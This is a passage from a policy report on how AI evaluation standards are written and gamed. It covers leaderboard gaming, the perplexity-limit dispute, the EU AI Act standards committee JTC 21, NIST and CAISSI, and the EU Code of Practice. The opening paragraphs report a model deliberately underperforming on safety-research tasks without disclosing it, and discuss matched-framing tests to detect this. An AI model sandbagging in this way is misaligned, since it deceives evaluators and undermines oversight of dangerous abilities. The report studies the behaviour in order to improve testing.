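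The AES standard has specified the same cipher since 2001, so 25 years of attacks have all added to what people know about it. An AI company may replace its model several times in a year, and evidence about the old model only partly applies to the new one. A standard that takes three years to write therefore has to fix the evaluation method and let somebody update the test cases quickly, because it can't name particular models or fix a list of attacks. Whoever updates the test cases gains a good deal of power over the results.

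Unlike a cipher, a model may also behave differently when it is being tested. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of graded items when a coding task was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work on the safety version. Testers can look for such differences by running matched tasks under several descriptions, including some that give no sign of a test. If the scores differ, the standard should require testers to use the highest score for a dangerous ability and the lowest for a safeguard.

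### How companies game and fund the measures

Companies have commercial reasons to do well on a popular test even if it isn't a standard. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, shows users answers from two anonymous models and ranks the models by which answers users prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few large companies could test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4.

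Picking the best of 27 variants inflates the score even if all of them are equally good, because every measured score includes some luck. If the errors are normally distributed, the best score will average about two standard errors above the true value. With a standard error of ten points, this adds about 20 points without any improvement. A fresh round of votes on the chosen variant would remove this inflation, so a standard could require a retest, or at least disclosure of how many variants were tested.

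Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google received 19.2% of the leaderboard's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with openly available weights shared 29.7%. The data is valuable because it shows what users ask and what they prefer. In one experiment, training a model with a large share of this data raised its win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the analysis and said they had announced their private testing policy in 2024 and invited all developers to submit more models. This reply addresses the charge of secrecy better than the charge of selective reporting.

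Llama 4 also shows why a standard has to specify which version of a model is tested. The variant that ranked second was an experimental one Meta had tuned for conversation. The version people could download ranked 32nd when it was added.

With FrontierMath, the problem was who owned the test. The research group Epoch AI launched this set of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024. A month later, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. It became widely known only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch had agreed not to disclose the partnership earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about it. Epoch later admitted it should have been more open with them.

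Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. It had agreed verbally not to, and Epoch was holding back a set that OpenAI couldn't see. In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3 and got about 10%. Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used a more powerful set-up and that the list of problems had changed, either of which could explain the gap with OpenAI's own result. The two laboratories disagreed about these same matters. But OpenAI's access to the answers made an innocent explanation harder to believe. A rule requiring the test's owner to disclose who funded the test and who has seen the questions would have taken little effort to follow.

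Kalkar and colleagues observe that the leading AI companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public can read. A precise standard limits this control because a company can't quietly drop a test that it requires.

### The perplexity proposal

In late 2026 two leading AI companies began to argue about a measure that might limit their own work. On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

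Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the actual tokens probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. A better model has a lower perplexity.

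The measure is cheap to run, requires no grader and can keep improving after models answer every question correctly. Developers already track it during training. A 2020 study led by Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, found that prediction improves smoothly as models grow and train on more data.

Kaplan nevertheless objects to using perplexity as a limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Kaplan gave Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable. Developers now get many abilities from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training rewards successful attempts. A model can learn to finish a day's programming this way without getting better at predicting ordinary text. Kaplan therefore expects a limit on perplexity to push companies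 towards more reinforcement learning, which would add abilities that perplexity doesn't measure.

Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game. A company under a limit wants its model to look weak, which takes much less skill than making it look strong on a leaderboard. For instance, a developer could slightly flatten a well-calibrated model's probabilities, shifting some from the most likely token to the others. The model's perplexity would get worse, but the most likely token at every step would stay the same. The result also depends on which passages the testers use, how they divide them into tokens, and whether they measure the model before or after its final training.

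Both companies have an interest in the outcome, since a limit would bind them and their competitors, and each may prefer a measure that favors its own models. But outsiders can check Kaplan's objections without trusting Anthropic. They can test the claim about gaming on any open model, and they can compare perplexity with results on practical tasks to see whether it tracks ability. A strict protocol could prevent some of the gaming by fixing the text and having an outside evaluator measure the model before the developer alters it. Perplexity still wouldn't reflect what reinforcement learning adds later. A standard could reasonably require companies to report perplexity as one figure, but a limit on dangerous abilities needs tests of those abilities by people who are trying hard to find them.

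## The committee writing standards for the EU AI Act

CEN and CENELEC set up a European committee called JTC 21 in June 2021. It is writing standards for the EU's AI Act, and authorities will presume that a company following these standards meets the parts of the Act they cover. That gives them much more force than a limit on perplexity, which would bind only the companies that agreed to it.

The standards cover what the Act calls high-risk AI systems. These include software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A separate Code of Practice covers the general-purpose models behind chatbots.

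### Starting before the law was finished

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, from risk management to cybersecurity. The EU adopted the AI Act the following year, so the experts started work while the Act's requirements could still change. In 2025 the Commission replaced its request with one that matched the final law.

The subject was also unusual for a product-safety committee because the AI Act protects fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination, as well as health and safety. In a September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman noted that JTC 21 would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how companies design and use AI. Engineers can test how much weight a lift cable holds, but they have no comparable way to settle how far a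 hiring tool's error rates for men and women should be allowed to differ.

The Commission wanted the standards by August 2025. The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin two or three years after August 2024, according to a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, so the first companies affected would have had a year to prepare. But in April 2025 CEN-CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that the work would extend into 2026.

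### A small group and a skipped vote

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures, aiming to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes.

First, the boards asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of experts who were already active to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The regular working groups would then receive each draft "for information and final comments" before it went to the public enquiry, when national bodies vote and anyone can comment through them.

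Under the second change, the committee skips the formal vote and publishes the standard if the enquiry result is positive. It deals with the comments from the enquiry in the next version, which it starts preparing immediately after publication.

*Speed vs Safety* (2025), a summary of the dispute by the law firm CMS, reports that several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Critics said that the smaller drafting group and missing steps weakened the "core principle of consensus". CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary, relied on existing rules and kept the enquiry open to everyone. According to CMS, the fast-tracked drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, subjects on which the committee was struggling especially to reach consensus.

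The drafting group is the easier of the two changes to defend, because a few people usually write better prose than a hundred, and the IETF also relies on editors. But an IETF editor writes down what the group has agreed, and the group can reopen any sentence on a public list. In JTC 21, a smaller group completed the text in private, and the working groups then got a final round of comments.

Postponing the comments is more worrying, because the enquiry is many outsiders' first chance to examine the draft and therefore when they're most likely to find mistakes. Suppose a national body supports a draft on bias but discovers that one of its formulas gives the wrong answer for small groups of people. The body can vote against the whole draft, or vote for it and hope that the next edition corrects the formula. Under the ordinary procedure, the committee could correct the formula first and then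 ask countries to approve the corrected draft.

The first standard to finish, EN 18286 on quality management, doesn't appear to have needed the shortened procedure. It was already close to its enquiry when the boards met, and iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry, records that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026. Its success is therefore little evidence of whether the shortened procedure produces good standards.

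### The law waits for the standards

In July 2026 the EU postponed the deadlines for high-risk AI systems through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which cites the delayed preparation of standards in its opening recitals. The regulation moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the first of these duties would have started.

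The postponement was reasonable for companies that had been waiting for a standard before redesigning their products. It also removed much of the reason for the emergency measures. In October 2025, the first duties were due to apply the following August, a few months before even the rushed standards would be ready, so every week saved would have shortened that gap. With another 16 months before the first duties apply, JTC 21 has time to correct serious faults that reviewers find in an enquiry, and publishing a text with known mistakes would be hard to justify.

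The EU has also set a precedent that a late standard can delay the law, which gives companies that would prefer to have no AI standard even less reason to hurry. Nobody has shown that anyone in JTC 21 stalled on purpose, and a changing law and a difficult subject could explain why the standards are late. But the next deadline will put less pressure on the committee if its members expect the EU to move it again.

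### Where the drafts stand

JTC 21 combined some of the Commission's ten subjects and divided others, so there isn't exactly one document for each subject. A draft European standard has the prefix "prEN", which changes to "EN" when the standards body adopts it.

| Subject | Document | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Adopted in July 2026 and cited in the *Official Journal* in October |
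| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft text available in July 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Working draft in October 2025 |
| Record-keeping, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | Trustworthiness was a fast-track subject from October 2025 |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | Trustworthiness was a fast-track subject from October 2025 |
| Datasets and bias | prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 | Fast-track subjects from October 2025 |
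| Conformity assessment | Separate draft | In the same working group as EN 18286 |

CEN-CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published Implementing Decision 2026/2274 in the *Official Journal*. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es. Citation came about three months after adoption.

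The cybersecurity draft came much later than EN 18286. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) includes a Slovenian edition of the draft dated July 2026, when EN 18286 had already completed its final vote. An enquiry normally lasts 12 weeks, so the draft was unlikely to meet the end-of-year target unless countries approved it the first time.

A provider can now build its quality-management system around a cited standard, about 14 months before the first duties apply. That system is supposed to organise the provider's work on risk, data, accuracy and security, but the standards for that work come later, so a provider that starts early may have to revise its procedures.

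### What EN 18286 requires

EN 18286 is a management-system standard. Its October 2025 enquiry draft is about 55 pages long and applies to providers of any size in any industry.

For example, under the draft, a company that sells software for ranking job applications first works out which legal requirements apply and writes a strategy for meeting them. It assigns responsibilities and makes sure its staff are competent. It then plans how to design, test and document the software, manage the data and control what suppliers contribute. After the sale, it monitors how the software performs, reports serious incidents and corrects anything that doesn't conform. An auditor can ask for evidence of each step.

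The standard still gives the auditor no limit on how often the software may rank a good applicant last. The draft explains that quality here can be understood as compliance with all the AI Act's requirements for providers, but the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A company that wants a number won't find one in the quality standard or the Act, and has to wait for the separate draft on accuracy.

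The definitions leave a similar gap. The draft takes its definition of effectiveness from ISO's common text for management systems, where it means the extent to which an organisation carries out its plans and achieves the planned results. A company with modest plans can be very effective in this sense. Only the law prevents it from planning too little, so the standard works only as well as the people who judge whether a plan satisfies the law.

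EN 18286 nevertheless fits the Act better than ISO/IEC 42001, which the Commission rejected partly because its idea of risk didn't match the Act's. The draft of EN 18286 explicitly requires providers to address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It includes tables that match its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001 and of ISO 9001, the general quality standard, so companies can reuse much of their existing work. However, its procedure for consulting people about fundamental rights is in an "informative" annex, which gives guidance but sets no requirements.

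ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, worked on EN 18286 from the beginning. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) presents the standard as strengthening safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI through practical processes that others can verify. ANEC has an interest in praising a document it helped write, but its support counts against the idea that companies simply wrote the standard for themselves.

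### Measurable requirements and the provider's choice

Under the Commission's checklist for harmonised standards, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. The draft of EN 18286 has clauses called "Resources" and "Competence". These are justified because Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers to have a quality-management system, and a standard for such a system has to regulate the company. But the Commission can hold the drafts on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to the checklist's criterion.

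In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts against the checklist. The European Commission later said the main problems they found were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission didn't say whether the drafts had too much or too little detail, but too little seems more likely, because the checklist requires reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices.

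Some subjects suit measurable requirements better than others:

- For record-keeping, a standard can list the events that a system must log, and a tester can check whether the log contains them.
- For cybersecurity, it can name the attacks that testers must try and how long they must keep trying.
- For accuracy, a single number makes little sense, because the same document has to cover a hiring tool and a medical scanner.
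- For human oversight, a standard can require a stop button, but it's much harder to measure whether a tired employee will notice that the system is wrong.

A standard can let the provider set the accuracy threshold and still be strict about everything else. Of the eight matters an evaluation standard has to settle, the threshold depends most on how people will use the system. The committee could specify how to choose test cases, calculate uncertainty and report abandoned runs, then require the provider to justify its threshold in public. If the draft also lets providers choose the metric and the test data, the providers of two hiring tools could both declare 95% accuracy but have measured different things.

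Another option is to set thresholds in standards for a single industry, often called vertical standards. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) discuss both vertical and general standards in *Making digital regulation work*, and base their recommendations on the difficulties that AI providers face. Experts in medical imaging could agree on an acceptable miss rate for one kind of scan more easily than JTC 21 could agree on one for all AI. But vertical standards would require many more committees, and small companies already struggle to follow the work of one. Kilian runs a company that tests AI systems, so he has a commercial interest in how these standards develop.

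### Who sits on JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, published a count of JTC 21's participants in January 2025. It classified 55% of the 143 people as working for companies or consultancies, 16% in academia and 9% in civil society. The membership list on the committee's internal platform doesn't show employers, so the group had to classify each person by other means.

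A survey two months later seemed to show the opposite. JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness, led by the European Trade Union Confederation, sent the experts a questionnaire in March 2025. According to the European Commission, the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts.

Both results could be correct, because the majority depends on a few people. Business participants made up 55% of the 143, or about 79 people. If eight of them were self-employed consultants who called themselves "independent" in the questionnaire, the business count would fall to 71, just under half. A consultant can be an independent expert or the paid representative of a large company, and neither count distinguishes between the two. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore asked for consultants to declare their clients, which would be more informative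 than another count.

A head count also treats every participant as equally influential, though some attend every meeting and write pages of text while others joined once and never came back. Countries cast the final votes, and the figures don't show which participants influenced their national bodies or who joined the small drafting group. Since the boards wanted people who were already active, the group probably favoured those whose employers could pay for many meetings, though a few campaigners would also qualify.

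#### The roles of societal groups

EU law gives four "Annex III organisations" a formal place in the standards system to represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers. All four follow JTC 21, and some have real influence. Small Business Standards provides the chair of the working group responsible for quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. ANEC, the consumer organisation, has experts in every working group. ECOS, the environmental organisation, mostly observes.

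The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that JTC 21 has an exceptionally high number of civil-society experts compared with other committees. That may well be true, but most committees have very few, and JTC 21 needs them more than most because it deals with discrimination and human oversight.

A lack of money also limits what these groups can do. The EU gives the four organisations an average of about €4.2 million a year in total, for work on all the subjects that European standards cover. The Commission's 2025 evaluation of the system found that they still struggled with the length of the process, the cost of taking part and a shortage of people with the right skills.

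The Commission defends industry's large role by arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications requires people who know how the systems work, and that companies are the main users of the finished standards. The need for expertise is a good reason to include companies. Their being the main users is a weaker one, because the standards are also partly meant to protect people who will never use them, such as job applicants rejected by a hiring tool.

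Even a perfect list of participants' employers would show only who had the opportunity to influence the standards. The working documents that might show who used that opportunity are confidential, and a code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who said what. Companies have had plenty of opportunity to weaken the AI standards, but no public record shows whether they have.

### The legal checks

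Two judgments of the EU's highest court define how far the Commission must supervise this private process. The first, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), began when an Irish builder sued the supplier of stone that had damaged a new building. A harmonised standard covered the stone, and the court held that such standards form part of EU law. It ruled this way partly because the Commission requests the standards, monitors their drafting in detail and checks the result.

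The second judgment, *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), arose from a case brought by two non-profit organisations that wanted free access to standards on toy safety. The court ordered disclosure of the standards because people need to be able to read the law. The Commission interprets this duty to disclose as beginning when it cites a standard in the *Official Journal*. That would mean the duty has applied to EN 18286 since October 2026, even though standards bodies sell the text.

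*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter from the European Ombudsman to the Commission, points out that the court took no position on whether the public may also see a committee's agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The Commission treats the question as closed, and adds that disclosing preparatory material would harm the commercial interests of CEN-CENELEC, which earns money from selling finished standards. A list of participants' employers seems unlikely to reduce those sales.

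#### Before citation

The Commission's assessment is the most important of the checks. Seven Commission officials were registered as observers in JTC 21 in early 2026, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. They attend meetings and explain the law but don't draft or vote. The Commission relies on its own staff and the Joint Research Centre for the final assessment, although it often hires outside consultants for other subjects.

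Close involvement helps officials catch problems early. It could also make them reluctant to reject a text they have followed for years, especially when companies are waiting for it. The Commission says it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard satisfies the law and the committee followed the rules. An official can therefore reject a draft that ignores a legal requirement, but has much weaker grounds for objecting to a test that meets the legal requirements but is mediocre.

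The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had made several improvements since *James Elliott*, including guidance for officials who check standards, a new template for requests and a handbook on European standardisation. The handbook dates from 2015, a year before the judgment, so it can't have been a response.

If a standard fails the assessment, the Commission can consider writing its own "common specifications" under Article 41 of the Act. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, and said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps left by late standards. The threat of common specifications could work like the agency deadline in Farrell and Simcoe's model, since a committee that can't agree would lose control of the text. The threat works only if the committee believes the Commission has the staff and the will to carry it out.

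#### After citation

The European Parliament or any member state can file a formal objection if it thinks a cited standard doesn't fully meet the legal requirements. The Commission then keeps the citation, restricts it or withdraws it. A restriction is useful because it can remove the presumption of conformity from one bad clause and leave it in place for the rest. But the Commission would be reviewing its own decision to cite the standard, and a person harmed by an AI system can't start the procedure and would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to act.

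### The Ombudsman's decision

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and make consultants disclose their clients. It also asked for access to minutes and working documents, and for a better balance of interests. Anjinho opened an inquiry that September with 13 questions and a request to inspect documents, including a list of members' employers.

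One question was whether the Commission would apply the rules for its own expert groups, which advise it on policy. The Commission refused because members of those groups must have no conflict of interest. In JTC 21, this would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. That's a good objection to banning conflicts of interest but not to disclosing them, since a Microsoft engineer could still take part if members' employers were listed publicly. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

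On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission. The Ombudsman credited it with concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, a meaningful review of the standards' substance before approval, and efforts to involve civil society. The Ombudsman also made a series of suggestions on transparency. The Ombudsman's news release, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), gives the suggestions more prominence than the finding.

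The two parts of the decision are compatible because the Ombudsman investigates whether EU institutions behave properly, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside that remit. The Commission can follow all the current rules while the committee's work remains closed to the public. A finding of no maladministration is therefore evidence about the Commission's supervision, but little evidence about whether a company captured a draft.

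It's also unclear how much more the Commission could demand. In April 2026 Anjinho asked whether it had any legal means to require the standards bodies to be open during drafting. The current regulation requires them to publish a work programme and report on who takes part, but the Commission considers their internal rules a matter for them to decide. For AI, the Commission already receives a report every six months on how CEN and CENELEC have involved small companies and societal groups, and it could ask for figures on employers in the same report.

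A stronger remedy would be a legal requirement for standards bodies to publish participants' employers and consultants' clients whenever a standard will support EU law. The Parliament and national governments could add this requirement to the regulation that the Commission has proposed to replace the 2012 one on European standardisation. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomes the Commission's proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes openness in computing.

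## Government institutes, chaired drafting and industry consortia in AI

JTC 21 took five years to produce its first standard for the AI Act. Governments and companies that want AI standards sooner have tried other processes. NIST writes guidance itself and has started preparing detailed drafts to hand to standards bodies. The European Commission had independent experts write a code for general-purpose AI. Technology companies have formed consortia that publish their own tests and advice.

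| | Who drafts | Who comments | Who decides | Who pays | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST zero drafts | NIST staff | Anyone | NIST, then the formal committees | US government | A first full draft in July 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent chairs and vice-chairs | About 1,000 registered participants | The chairs, then the Commission and member states | European Commission | A finished code in July 2025 |
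| AILuminate | MLCommons working groups | Working-group participants and users of a trial version | MLCommons | Mainly member companies | A benchmark in December 2024 |
| Frontier Model Forum | Its staff and member companies | Mainly members | Its members | Member companies | Technical reports and an agreement to share information |

### Government institutes

Anyone can comment on NIST's draft AI guidance, but nobody votes on it and no objector can hold it up. Researchers from Princeton University, for example, responded to its benchmark guidance by sending in their findings on how reliable AI agents are. After the Dual EC affair, NIST adopted rules that include a promise to explain how it deals with comments, but these rules cover only its cryptographic standards.

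#### Zero drafts

In March 2025 NIST began a pilot project to write "zero drafts". *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) describes these as preliminary drafts of standards that are "as thorough as possible". NIST chooses a topic, publishes an outline and then a draft, and revises the draft after comments. It then submits the revised draft to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If both committees take up the proposal, it goes through the usual stages and ballots.

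NIST hopes to speed up standards-writing and to hear from people who don't normally take part. The second aim is easier to achieve, because emailing NIST is much less demanding than joining a national committee. Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* also lists NIST's own AI consortium and listening sessions organised by outside groups as sources of input.

There is less evidence so far that zero drafts save time. NIST offered four topics and picked two: documentation of AI models and datasets, and testing of AI systems. The first full draft, on documentation, appeared 16 months after the project began. The testing draft was still an outline in July 2026. The experts in SC 42 are free to reopen all of the text, so a zero draft will save time only if they accept most of it.

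The documentation draft contains templates for describing a model or dataset, so an auditor can check whether a company has filled in the required fields. But it doesn't cover whole AI systems, because NIST found too little research on documenting them. A company could therefore describe its model completely without mentioning the external filters that stop it from answering dangerous requests. NIST has asked reviewers how to close this gap. The testing draft will offer a general framework and won't focus on specific methods, so it won't settle how many times a tester should repeat a request.

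NIST's descriptions of its own role understate the advantage of writing the first complete text. Its *Extended Outline* (2025) promised that the agency would have "no greater influence" over the final standard than a typical contributor. In the July 2026 draft, NIST expects to "contribute heavily" but to be "just one voice among many". The United States got Dual EC, a random-number generator, into an ISO standard by submitting a full replacement for the committee's draft. Documentation templates are far less dangerous, and NIST is writing them in public, but delegates from other countries will still be editing an American text.

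#### CAISSI

The US government's centre for AI testing, part of NIST, started in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

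The centre's other jobs give it a reason to test American models leniently. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is industry's main point of contact in the government. It is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards.

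The Associated Press reported on 8 November 2026 that the US centre for AI safety had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

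The centre has also stopped publishing its assessments of leading models. In June, Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the administration had ordered this, and in August Congress began asking why. However, the centre's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, after the reported order. One assessment isn't enough to establish what the order covers. But if the centre publishes only its findings on foreign models, Americans won't learn from it about the weaknesses of the systems most of them use.

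In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. Two former officials then told the Associated Press that the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the administration could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

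The White House has not been open about its rules for testing AI models. In June President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government early access to new models. Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, reported in July that officials were negotiating benchmarks and timelines with the companies. The White House finalised a testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce the key documents.

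CAISI still publishes guidance on methods. In October it issued advice on handling AI incidents jointly with the NSA and other agencies, and on 24 November NIST released its draft on uplift studies for public comment. The public can therefore read the centre's advice on testing AI, but can't check whether the centre follows it when testing American models.

#### The British institute and the international network

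The United Kingdom also set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. If the Associated Press's figure is right, it has about $80 million a year. It belongs to a government department and relies on developers to give it access voluntarily, so ministers could put it under similar pressure. One safeguard is that its testing software, Inspect, is free, so other people can rerun a test without relying on the institute's account of it.

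Ten governments, counting the EU as one, launched a network of such institutes in November 2024. The network, whose original name included "AI Safety Institutes", is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to NIST, it has published a list of key practices and open questions for measuring AI. Its members have also run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same models. These exercises can reveal where institutes interpreted the same instructions differently, as independent implementations can at the IETF. The network can't require anyone, including its own members, to follow its practices.

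### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act called for a code of practice to help developers of general-purpose models follow the law. After an open call, the European Commission's AI Office selected independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to lead four working groups. One chair was Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher and Turing Award winner. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, and the Commission had already received almost 430 submissions to a written consultation, according to its *Kick-off plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place online*.

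The chairs published the final Code on 10 July 2025, about 40 weeks after that meeting. ISO's default periods for voting and comment alone last almost as long. The Code was due on 2 May, but it was ready a few weeks before the first duties for general-purpose models began in August.

This speed meant short deadlines for participants. They had from 19 December to 15 January to comment on the second draft and 19 days in March for the third, whereas an ISO enquiry lasts 12 weeks. In the European Commission's *Second draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs acknowledged the "short timeframe" since the first round of feedback and said they had concentrated on clarifications and detail.

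With so many participants, few could speak. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* reports that ten preselected people could speak at each meeting, while others submitted written questions and questionnaires. The chairs also used live polls, according to the European Commission's *Second draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, but participants had no vote on the text. An IETF group should answer every objection, but the chairs had no duty to do so.

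#### How discrimination left the mandatory list

The Code requires developers of the most advanced models to assess "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale dangers that come from what those models can do. Its treatment of large-scale illegal discrimination changed from draft to draft.

| Draft | Date | Treatment of large-scale illegal discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First | November 2024 | Listed as a systemic risk |
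| Second | December 2024 | Still a systemic risk, but the draft added a weaker category of "additional risks" |
| Third | March 2025 | Moved to the risks for "potential consideration" |
| Final | July 2025 | Not among the four risks that every signatory to the safety chapter must assess |

The final list has four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so their assessments can still cover discrimination. But a developer has much more room to conclude that its model poses no such risk.

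Google and Microsoft both lobbied for this change between the second and third drafts. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, found identical wording in the two companies' confidential papers. That strongly suggests the companies coordinated, though it doesn't show what persuaded the chairs, who may have accepted a legal argument. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and a fairly weak model can also discriminate against job applicants.

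The narrower list may follow the wording of the law more closely, but it does not account for scale. If thousands of employers use hiring tools built on the same model, one bias can lead all of them to reject the same applicants. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human-rights group, also objected to the third draft's condition that a risk had to be reasonably foreseeable, because developers would decide what was foreseeable.

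The copyright rules became weaker at the same time. A duty of "due diligence" on other people's datasets became a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to get information about them. Anyone can follow these changes because each draft was public, whereas JTC 21's working documents are confidential.

#### Privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory's main complaint is that large developers had much better access to the chairs than anyone else. The chairs held dedicated workshops with model providers, and 15 US companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. Sources told the group that other participants never received the minutes, despite a promise to share them. Civil-society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft. Van der Geest said they learned then that only minor changes were still possible.

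Most of the other participants followed the work through crowded online meetings. They submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants couldn't unmute themselves or write comments during meetings. One of them, Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council, couldn't get a full list of participants, so she wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

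The consultants who helped run the process had business ties to the developers. Wavestone, for instance, had won a Microsoft partner award. Its consortium reportedly collected questions and summarised written comments for the drafting. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties don't automatically create a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. The Commission didn't reply to the group before publication.

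Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that developers were "heavily outweighed" by other participants. Developers were outnumbered, but a seat in an online meeting of hundreds is worth much less than an invitation to a small workshop. Jimmy Farrell, of the think tank Pour Demain, saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, because the AI Act didn't oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. In the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs said they strove to make the process "as transparent and accessible to stakeholders as possible". IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, called the final text "co-designed by AI stakeholders".

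The chairs had good reason to consult the developers, but withholding the minutes is much harder to defend. If other experts had seen the minutes, they could have challenged what the companies said before the chairs relied on it.

#### Who signed

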